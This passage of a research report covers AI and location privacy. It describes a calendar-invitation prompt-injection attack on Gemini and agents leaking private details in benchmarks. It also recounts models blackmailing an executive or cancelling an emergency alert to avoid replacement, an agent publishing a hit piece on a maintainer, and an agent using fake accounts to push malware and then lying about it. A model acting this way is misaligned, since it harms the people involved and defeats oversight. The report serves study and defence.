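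Private individuals can also use these tools on officials. According to Biometric Update, a US senator has accused one such service of enabling people to dox immigration officers, and the company has responded. The accusation does not establish that anyone found an officer's home this way. None of the stalking cases above involved face search, although a victim might never learn that a stranger had identified them from a photo.

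### What a refusal achieves

An open-weight model is unlikely to have a private person's current address in its parameters, so someone who runs one to avoid the large chatbots would have to connect it to a web search. Paying a broker would be simpler. Persistent users also sometimes get past the refusals of commercial models. The Chinese police user, for example, obtained a list of 10 citizens from Claude after it had initially refused.

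A refusal is therefore most effective against people who would not make that effort. It also withholds the other information Grok gave without being asked, such as the relatives' addresses, which a user would then have to gather and check one by one. It would probably not have stopped Amy Boyer's killer, who kept placing orders for weeks.

Chatbot companies can often see warning signs in what a user writes, while a broker usually sees only a name and a payment. OpenAI saw Zhou's threats in his own words, over two months, and could act on them. Once a user moves to an open-weight model or a broker, the chatbot company can no longer see such threats, so a company that only refuses requests, without looking at what else the user has written, may lose its best chance to help the victim. Looking requires staff to read some very private conversations, including those of people who are angry but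 will never hurt anyone.

Even if a chatbot always refused to help find someone, data brokers would still sell people's home addresses. Sherman argues that AI companies help keep those addresses on sale by lobbying for a general right to collect anything "publicly available", which brokers also rely on. He expects the companies to improve their chatbots' answers but not to change this position, because their models depend on scraped data. The two issues are less closely connected than he suggests, since a company could defend its right to train a model on public web pages and still support a ban on selling home addresses.

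## How can an AI assistant's access to its user's data be turned against that user?

An AI assistant may have its user's address even if it refuses to look up a stranger's. People connect assistants to their email, calendar and phone to get more help, and this delegated access brings together records that a stalker would otherwise have to collect one by one. An outsider can exploit the access by planting instructions in something the assistant reads, as the criminal in the earlier scenario table does. Someone who shares the account can ask the assistant for the information directly. An assistant can also reveal the information to the wrong person by mistake, even if nobody has tampered with it.

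### What an assistant can read and do

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), its assistant, Gemini, can use emails, files, calendar events and photos from connected apps. Its mobile app can also use contacts, call and message logs and whatever is on the screen. Gemini can send messages, phone a restaurant, book a taxi through another app, shop, and use websites where the user is logged in. Through Google Home it can control lights, heating and locks. Google warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise it closely.

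Much of this access is off until the user agrees to it. The table draws on Google's notice, its announcement of Personal Intelligence (the feature that links Gemini to a user's apps), OpenAI's help pages, and Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*.

| Product | On from the start | Only after the user switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | The user's general area, from the internet connection or from home and work addresses saved in the Google account | Precise location from the device; Personal Intelligence, app by app |
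| ChatGPT | An approximate location from the internet connection | Location from the device |
| ChatGPT through Apple's Siri | Nothing | Passing requests to ChatGPT, with a question before any information is shared |

A single decision can give an assistant access to more data than the user expects. Turning on location sharing in ChatGPT also turns on precise location, though phone users may be able to turn precise location off again. Once a user enables Personal Intelligence, every new Gemini chat uses it by default. Gemini may also receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Maps, even when the precise setting in the Google app is off.

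Google and OpenAI both limit how much precise location they keep. Google stores only a general area that is larger than 3 square kilometres (a circle with a radius of about 1 km) and has at least 1,000 users. OpenAI deletes precise coordinates after each answer, according to The Keyword. But if an answer names a nearby café, the name stays in the chat history of either product and may reveal more than the stored area does.

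### Instructions in an invitation

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, so it can mistake part of the email for a request. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions into an email, invitation or document, and the victim's assistant carries them out with the victim's permissions.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on Gemini, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address, but no password. The victim had to have connected Gemini to Google's email or calendar, and had to ask it about messages or meetings, as many users do every day. Attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android, and attacks on the home also required devices that Gemini could control.

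The victim's calendar also had to accept the invitation. Users can block invitations from strangers, but the researchers think most people keep the default setting. Blocking strangers would not stop a spouse or a boss, who are among the people the researchers suggest might want to track the victim.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, one of which relies on someone else's earlier demonstration. With a planted instruction, the researchers could make Gemini:

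- open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location through its internet address
- start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user
- send out the titles of six meetings, or the subject line of an email
- open the windows, switch on the boiler or turn on the lights
- delete an event from the calendar

The paper's "geolocation" attack reveals only the user's town or neighbourhood. The stolen calendar may be worse for someone in hiding, because an event title such as "new school, meet head teacher" can reveal where she will be and why. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classes the video attack as spyware, but notes that the attacker has no channel for further commands and no guarantee that the instruction will take effect.

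Nassi and colleagues rated video streaming, opening the windows and stealing emails as critical risks, and finding the user's location as a high risk. They put 73% of the threats at high or above, but their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice because they ran it against two products. A bigger problem is that they rated almost every attack "very likely" without considering how often it works. The rating averages six other factors, such as the equipment and skill an attacker needs, so it shows that the attacks are easy to try.

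The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on its live product. Google still changed Gemini in response before the paper came out in August. It added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software that tries to detect planted instructions.

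Nassi and colleagues estimate that defences could cut the risk of geolocation from high to low, and the critical risks to medium. An attacker would then need expert knowledge, powerful computers and months of preparation. They did not rerun the attacks to check this. Their estimate also assumes five defences of their own, which only partly match the three Google describes.

### Someone who already has the password

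An abusive partner seldom needs a sophisticated attack. In a 2018 study with 89 participants, Freed, Palmer and colleagues found that many attacks in violent relationships are technically simple. The abuser is often logged in to the victim's account or holding her phone, and uses the same interface she does. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) notes that he may legally own the device or account, or may have forced her to share the password.

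In a case reported by The Independent that involved no AI, "Elise" was staying in a shelter run by the British charity Refuge when her ex-partner wrote to her, "I know where you are." Her support worker discovered that he had access to her email account, which let him see her live location, her map searches, and her appointments with solicitors, doctors and the jobcentre.

Elise's ex-partner had to look in several places and put the answers together, which a connected assistant could do for him. Someone logged in to an account with Gemini's memory summary can type "What do you know about me?" and read what Gemini has stored about the account's owner. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list that users could edit, and since 2025 it has been able to draw on all past conversations, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*. Those conversations may include things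 a woman never put in her calendar, such as which towns she could afford to move to.

Couples and families who share one subscription can accidentally cause the same exposure. Tom's Guide's *Think twice before sharing your AI subscription* warns that memory can bring up one person's information in another person's chat, and that linked apps may also expose that person's files.

Deleting records only partly protects the user. Google says that after a user deletes an email or photo from a connected app, Gemini's answers may not change until days later, so a woman who deletes the confirmation for her new flat may still have an assistant that can describe it. NNEDV's *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide from the American network of domestic violence organisations, says a court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. Those chats don't reappear on her phone,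 so they are a danger mainly if her abuser is also her opponent in a lawsuit.

Nobody knows how often abusers use assistants this way. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 about chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of them on a single companion chatbot. Refuge (2025) reports that referrals to its team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse rose by 62% in the first nine months of 2025, but that figure covers everything from tracking software to online banking and doesn't isolate the role of assistants. Abuse through assistants is plausible mainly because abusers already use victims' email accounts in the same way.

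### The right fact in the wrong setting

An assistant can also expose its user while trying to help. Suppose a woman asks it to tell a family group chat that she will miss Sunday lunch. The assistant checks her calendar and explains that she is moving into a flat in Leeds. A cousin in the group still talks to the woman's ex-husband and could tell him where she is moving.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. It holds that each setting in which people share information has norms about who may receive it and on what terms, and that privacy fails when sharing breaks those norms, whether or not the information was secret. A patient who gives her doctor her address expects an ambulance crew to get it but not her employer. The theory suits location data because dozens of people may properly know a woman's address even when it must be kept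 from one particular man.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI agents respect such norms. They built a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list, and gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague an update. For each request, they listed what the message had to include and what it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked something that should have been left out in 67.9% of the tasks.

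Of the tasks each model attempted, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked data in 14.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked data in 18.8% of all tasks, but it refused 41.9% of them, and its leak rate on the tasks it attempted was 32.4%.

Those tests gave the agents the apps' contents as text. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the apps themselves. Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or similar output, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user asked Opus to check a to-do list and send the remaining items to someone called Nora as a status update. Opus sent all 12, including ones about a vet and a dry-cleaner. A human assistant might have done the same, so not every leak in these tests is a clear mistake.

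*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. It gave 12 agents 936 tasks across 11 kinds of application, including email, travel booking and WhatsApp. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also depended on the program running the model, and Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different program.

The results by type of information are more worrying for anyone in hiding: the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details. Information from the calendar leaked most often. Agents seem to protect information that looks sensitive in any context, but a hotel reservation looks harmless unless the agent considers who will read it.

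Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so neither set of rates estimates how often assistants leak in ordinary use. The labels are fairly sound, since a human checker agreed with 94.3% of a sample of items that Guo and colleagues' test treated as private. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models and types of information.

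When Guo and colleagues repeated each task, the share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked at least once rose from 32.5% with one run to 46.0% with five. If every task had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on each run, the share would have risen to about 86% (1 − 0.675^5). Most leaks must therefore come from the same tasks each time, so a developer could find many of them by testing before release.

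An agent doesn't have to leak to be useful. All 12 agents tested by Guo and colleagues completed at least 93% of their tasks, and the most careful leaked about a third as often as the worst. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, did find that agents which passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more, but the correlation was modest (0.40).

### What reduces the risk, and what it costs

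The best-measured defence, adding an instruction to the model, is also the easiest to implement. Goel and Gurevych tested three instructions, one at a time, on three models. The first told the model to read only what the task required, the second gave it a short checklist on appropriate sharing, and the third required it to name the recipient and state what that person should receive before writing the message. They also tested a separate model that removed sensitive details from each finished message.

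| Defence | Tasks with a leak | Tasks with all the necessary information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 63% |
| One of the three instructions | 12.5% to 15.4% | 79% to 86% |
| Separate filter | 10.2% | 22.5% |

The filter leaked the least but ruined most of the messages, because it didn't know what each task needed. The instructions made the agents both more careful and more useful, so developers have little reason not to use similar ones. However, the instruction to read only what was necessary made some answers less helpful. None of these tests included an attacker, and a planted instruction might override a developer's.

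Narrower permissions follow the principle of least privilege, but they make an assistant less useful. An assistant that can't read the calendar, for example, can't remind its user of a dentist's appointment. None of these studies measured how much harm narrower permissions prevent. Current products also grant access by app more than by task. Gemini automatically uses an available app when a request calls for it, so a calendar connected for one appointment remains open to later requests. When Gemini asks permission to act, users can choose "Always allow", "Allow for this chat" or "Allow once", which is the safest option but also the most tedious.

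Approximate location reveals less than precise location. Google now lets Chrome users on Android share only their approximate location with websites, which is enough for weather and local news but not for navigation. An area about 1 km in radius hides which house someone lives in but still reveals the town she has fled to. Sharing only approximate location also doesn't hide an address in an email. Google has published no figures on how many people the option protects.

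Requiring an assistant to get the user's approval before it acts could stop both planted instructions and the assistant's own mistakes. If Gemini had to show the woman the family message before sending it, she could delete the part about Leeds. But each request interrupts the user, and people who get many of them may start to approve without reading. The requirement also has to cover actions that look trivial, such as opening a web page, which is how the researchers got the phone's location and the meeting titles out.

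The most direct defense against prompt injection is to separate trusted from untrusted content, so that the assistant treats the user's words as instructions and everything from outside as material to read. Gemini already kept its component agents' working material separate, but the central model that directed them read their output, including planted text. Nassi and colleagues propose that once an assistant has read outside content, it should not start another app without the user's approval. They also suggest running a request with and without the outside content and asking the user if the results differ. This would roughly double the computing for those requests and interrupt legitimate ones, such as adding a flight from an airline's email to the calendar. The reduction in risk is again the researchers' estimate.

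Most of these measures are designed for a phone that only its owner uses. An abusive partner who is logged in as the user can approve every confirmation himself, and the assistant treats his questions as trusted content. Narrower permissions still help if he can't reconnect the apps, and so do Gemini's temporary chats, which aren't added to its memory. A separate account with a new password would help the user more, unless he can force her to give him that password too.

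## Could an AI system target a person on its own initiative?

An AI agent might threaten, deceive or hurt a person because that person is in the way of its task, without anyone telling it to. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments since 2025, and in 2026 it affected real people. An assistant can also reveal someone's address by mistake or because an outsider has hijacked it.

### The argument

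The argument that a misaligned system could harm a particular person has five steps:

1. An AI agent has a goal. Its user or developer may have set the goal, or it may have emerged in training.
2. Somebody stands in the way, for instance by planning to replace the agent or by rejecting its work.
3. The agent already holds personal data about that person, or can find some.
4. Pressure, deception or harm would bring the agent closer to its goal.
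5. Neither the agent's training nor anyone watching it prevents the attempt.

An agent could do all of this without malice. The first two steps are ordinary, since any agent that submits work for approval will sometimes have it rejected. The third is also ordinary for an agent that can read a company's email or search the web. Disagreements about the danger are mostly about how often harming someone would help an agent, and how reliably training and supervision would stop the agent from doing so.

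*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines the threat as an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. It compares this agent to an employee who seems loyal and passes every security check but subtly misunderstands what the organisation wants. The paper argues that no test before release can detect the problem, but this follows only from its definition. In practice, tests have caught a lot of bad behaviour.

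### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the instructions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. The emails then showed that the company was moving away from that goal, and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the company's new goals. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair, but nobody told the model to threaten him.

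Anthropic also built a more extreme version, in which Kyle was stuck in a server room with lethal levels of oxygen and heat. The model could cancel an automatic alert to the emergency services, although its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. The table gives results for some of the models, with each figure based on 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Cancelled the emergency alert |
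|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

Seven of the ten models in the server-room test let Kyle die in more than half of their runs. Anthropic left out models that often cancelled the alert even when they had no conflict with him, because those models had probably misunderstood the scenario.

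The middle columns show that the models had different triggers. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle unless its instructions gave it a goal that he threatened, while the prospect of replacement was enough for Claude Opus 4 to do so. When Anthropic removed both the goal and the threat, no model blackmailed him. Zero cases in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be high for a product with millions of users.

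The blackmail rates also don't include some of the harm. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat but told Kyle's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee.

An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. That is a large reduction from one line of text, but a company could hardly rely on an instruction that the model still violated more than a third of the time.

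### Was the experiment too contrived?

Most of the reasons for caution about these rates come from Anthropic itself. Its researchers kept rewriting the scenario until two Claude models misbehaved more often. They ruled out the honest alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. They also put the important facts close together, so the models may have treated the affair as a clue they were meant to use. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. The 96% therefore measures what Claude Opus 4 did after the researchers had removed its other choices, so an employer can't use it to estimate how often an email agent would blackmail someone.

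Anthropic replies that the researchers tuned the scenario on Claude models only, yet models from other companies blackmailed Kyle at similar rates. In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If it had only been acting out an obviously staged scenario, it should have blackmailed him more often when it wrote that it was in a test.

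The second reply is good but not conclusive. Claude Opus 4 called the situation real in only about 107 runs, and those runs may have differed in other ways that also made blackmail more likely. Its stated reasoning may also be unreliable, as in the photo tests.

The criticism that the compromising emails were too easy to find is now somewhat weaker. A model found an affair in Enron's real emails, though Carlini and colleagues had asked it for blackmail material.

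In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. The blackmail rates it reported are for models long since replaced. It also published the experiments' code, so a newer model might behave well partly because it recognises the scenario. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than these experiments.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free chart-drawing library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the request on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, according to Willison (2026).

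The post claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through his earlier contributions to build a story about hypocrisy. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the case fits the argument closely, because the agent's task was to get its code accepted, he was in the way, and it used information about him to pressure him. All of that information appears to have been public.

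How far the agent acted on its own initiative depends on what its operator had told it. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and described a set-up with minimal supervision, in which the agent ran on a schedule and used models from several providers. This account supports Shambaugh's view that nobody ordered the attack, but an operator who had asked for the post would also have a reason to say that the agent acted alone. If the operator had given the agent a general instruction to argue back forcefully, the case would fall somewhere between misuse and misalignment, even if the instruction did not mention Shambaugh.

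404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that much of the impressive activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from humans pretending to be AI. This doesn't show that a human wrote the post about Shambaugh, but it is a general reason to treat an anonymous operator's word as weaker evidence than a complete record of an agent's actions. Such a record exists for an incident that summer.

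### Fake accounts in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it challenged several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, and looked for code it could infect.

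The agent chose a project by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. One reason, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, was that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had also seen in the test network's records. The agent opened a GitHub account, submitted malicious code and emailed the developer, urging them to approve it.

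Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the developer publicly. The agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and said it had included the malicious part by accident. It used a second fake account to defend the first, and timed that account's endorsements to look independent, according to The Record. Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI and had begun to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the developer rejected it.

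AISI's *Incident Report* says that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people or told it not to. AISI found no resulting harm, but counted 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions came from 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

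The rate of 9 in 43 runs (21%) is a poor estimate of how often the model would attack outsiders elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Some runs also had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions. An impossible task may make an agent more likely to take unsanctioned action, though Mythos 5 also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

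Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could not attribute this to a fictional scenario, because the maintainer, the student and the website were real. But Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise, so it may not have understood that they were real.

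### Why the attack continued

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so it can continue from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

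With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside its task. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Like the instruction in the blackmail experiment, this one prevented the behaviour in most runs but not all.

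Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer fictional. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

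A simple misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The false statement that the victim is part of a game may also mislead another program that supervises the agent by reading its reasoning.

### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

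| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
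| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Why a model did or didn't attack matters as much as how often it did. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack where doing so is easier. Claude Opus 5's 1% rate may be more reassuring than GPT-5.5's zero. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it said that the results it was getting were fabricated.

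Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't tell whether training caused the improvement, because the newer models were also much more likely to flag a possible test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave worse when it detects none.

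Claude models' suspicion that they are being tested appears to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can say how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

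### What personal data the agents used

| Case | What people gave the agent | What it obtained itself | Location data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | All the company's email, including the affair, and permission to send messages unsupervised | Nothing | In one version, an email saying an executive was on a flight; the threat did not depend on it |
| Server-room scenario | Power to cancel emergency alerts | Nothing | Kyle's position, which the scenario supplied |
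| Attack on Shambaugh | The ability to post on GitHub and a website, with little supervision | A history of his contributions | None reported |
| AISI test | Internet access and software tools, with cyber filters off | GitHub accounts, email addresses, and the developer's email address and public code | None reported |

Nobody appears to have documented a case of an AI system locating a person to harm them without being told to. AISI's agent came closest. It picked out a real developer and found a way to contact them, but it was looking for a route into a computer, so the developer's home address would not have helped it.

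An agent can be expected to use whatever information serves its goal, including location data if frightening a person or physically reaching them would help. A clinic appointment in Kyle's calendar, for example, could have served as leverage just as well as his affair, but Anthropic's main experiment did not give the models that option.

The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring, because a stalking victim would have no detailed record of what an agent had done. Anthropic and AISI know what happened in their own tests because they kept such records.

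### How likely is it?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its current models is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. However, that part of the report concerns high-stakes settings and much of it is about catastrophe, while a model could ruin one person's life without causing anything close to a catastrophe.

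*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth that Anthropic found when it searched for others. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found no further case as serious. This is good evidence that such behaviour is rare across everything its models do internally. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a second look, and an agent without internet access can't contact a stranger. The scan also seems to have covered internal work rather than customers' agents.

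Another argument is that models have better motives than their critics fear. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) looks at recent models that showed some signs of scheming and finds that they were not typical malicious schemers. One model, GLM-5.3, wrote that resisting shutdown was a pattern that training must not reinforce. This is reassuring about agents that might act to preserve themselves, as some did in the blackmail experiment. It is less reassuring about the behaviour AISI saw, because Mythos 5 probably had no motive beyond completing its assignment and still tried to discredit a student who was telling the truth.

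The best reason for concern is that no one asked for any of this, and that people, not technical barriers, stopped the worst of it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Anthropic adds that such situations become more likely as companies use more agents. To illustrate with invented numbers, if agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in ten million led an agent to threaten or deceive someone in its way, there would be ten such attempts a day.

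Deception and exposure are therefore serious risks now, since agents have already attempted both with access that many people would give them. The evidence that an agent would set out to injure someone is far weaker and consists mainly of the server-room test, which Anthropic itself calls extremely contrived.

### What physical harm would require

An agent needed only a website to expose Shambaugh, but to injure him it would have needed to know where he was and have a way to act there.

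| Requirement | What deployed agents have today |
|---|---|
| Live location | Often their own user's, and sometimes that of people who share their location with the user; rarely a stranger's |
| Money or hired people | Some can shop or book services, often with the user's approval |
| Control of devices or vehicles | Some can operate locks, lights and heating in the user's home |
| Time unobserved | Often |

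A consumer assistant can't look up where a stranger's phone is, and a people-search record gives it only an address. The main systems that can locate a stranger's phone are those that governments have connected to phone networks, like Mali's, and the commercial products that show police a phone's movements. An agent with a login to one of these would have the data to follow almost anyone in it.

An ordinary assistant could most easily hurt its own user and the user's family, since it may know where they are and control devices in their home. The user is also the person most likely to switch it off or reject its work, which is the conflict the argument starts from. The damage would be limited in most homes because people can open a door from the inside or turn the heating down by hand, though someone very old or ill might not be able to.

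The server-room scenario shows that an agent could also cause death by preventing help from arriving. It would need only control over an alarm that someone depends on, not money, a weapon or an accomplice. Anthropic doesn't think current models would or should have such control. An operator can withhold it fairly easily by letting an agent raise an alarm but not cancel one.

Without a suitable device nearby, an agent would have to pay or trick someone into acting for it, and AISI's agent showed that a model may keep deceiving strangers after they object. But the more people an agent asks, the more likely it is that someone reports it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reporting the request. After 50 independent approaches, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one person had agreed and a 99.5% chance that at least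 one had reported it. A report helps only if someone can trace the agent and stop it in time. The agent might also hide its purpose, so that nobody realised there was anything to report.

Military systems come closest to combining these requirements. According to the Israeli officers, Where's Daddy? tracked men to their homes, but people decided whether to bomb the homes. A similar system that could also order the strike would have everything it needed to kill a particular person, if nobody intervened.

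Deployed agents can already go unobserved for days. Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic took much longer to find one of its own incidents, which happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. Test agents from OpenAI and Meta have also reached the real world. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the incidents.

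AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it requires staff to justify giving agents internet access. Private users who leave an agent running overnight usually have neither protection. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was still active on GitHub after he publicly described what it had done.

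## Which laws limit the data that such harm needs?

An AI agent can use only location records that somebody has collected and made available, and a law can forbid either step. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Limits on location data come from separate statutes, court rulings and settlements, each binding only some of the companies and agencies that hold the data.

### Collection

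No federal statute sets general limits on how American companies collect adults' location data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly makes up for this with its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but each of its orders binds only the company it names.

The FTC's order against General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary shows how much the agency can require. The FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process and sold precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. GM may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years it must, with some exceptions, get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars. It must also delete data on request and let drivers switch off precise location tracking if the car has the technology.

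The order does not bind other carmakers. It also mainly covers what GM itself does with the data, so it does little for a woman whose ex-husband is still logged in to the car's app, unless she can turn off the tracking herself.

In December 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Mobilewalla of keeping people's data from advertising auctions it had not won. The agency's order bars Mobilewalla from collecting auction data for any purpose except bidding. The order applies only to Mobilewalla, though, and many other firms see the data sent out in each auction.

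### Sale

In 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker in Idaho. It alleged that Kochava linked precise locations to names, home addresses and phone numbers and sold them together, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). Anyone who buys such data doesn't need to re-identify the people in it.

The FTC and Kochava filed a settlement on 4 May 2026. It bars Kochava and the subsidiary that now runs its broker business from selling, licensing or sharing sensitive location data unless the person has expressly agreed and requested the service that uses the data. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. They must also check their suppliers, and the order ends ten years after the court enters it, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules*.

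The order's weakness is its reliance on the term "sensitive". The complaint was about visits to places such as clinics, places of worship and shelters. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation criticises the order for narrowing the list of sensitive places and for not banning the use of sensitive data. Even a long list would mostly protect data about visits to such places. If a woman leaves a shelter for a rented flat, data showing her phone at the flat overnight would presumably not count as sensitive.

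According to the same commentary, the case did establish that the FTC has to show only that a practice is likely to cause harm. This is useful for victims like Julia, who cannot trace what a stalker bought and so could rarely prove actual harm.

Some states go further and ban the sale of precise location data, wherever the person was and even if they consented. Maryland's ban took effect in October 2025 and Oregon's in January 2026, and Virginia enacted one in April 2026. These laws generally define precise location as data from a technology such as GPS that places someone within 1,750 feet (about 533 metres). In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with that radius holds about 4,500 people.

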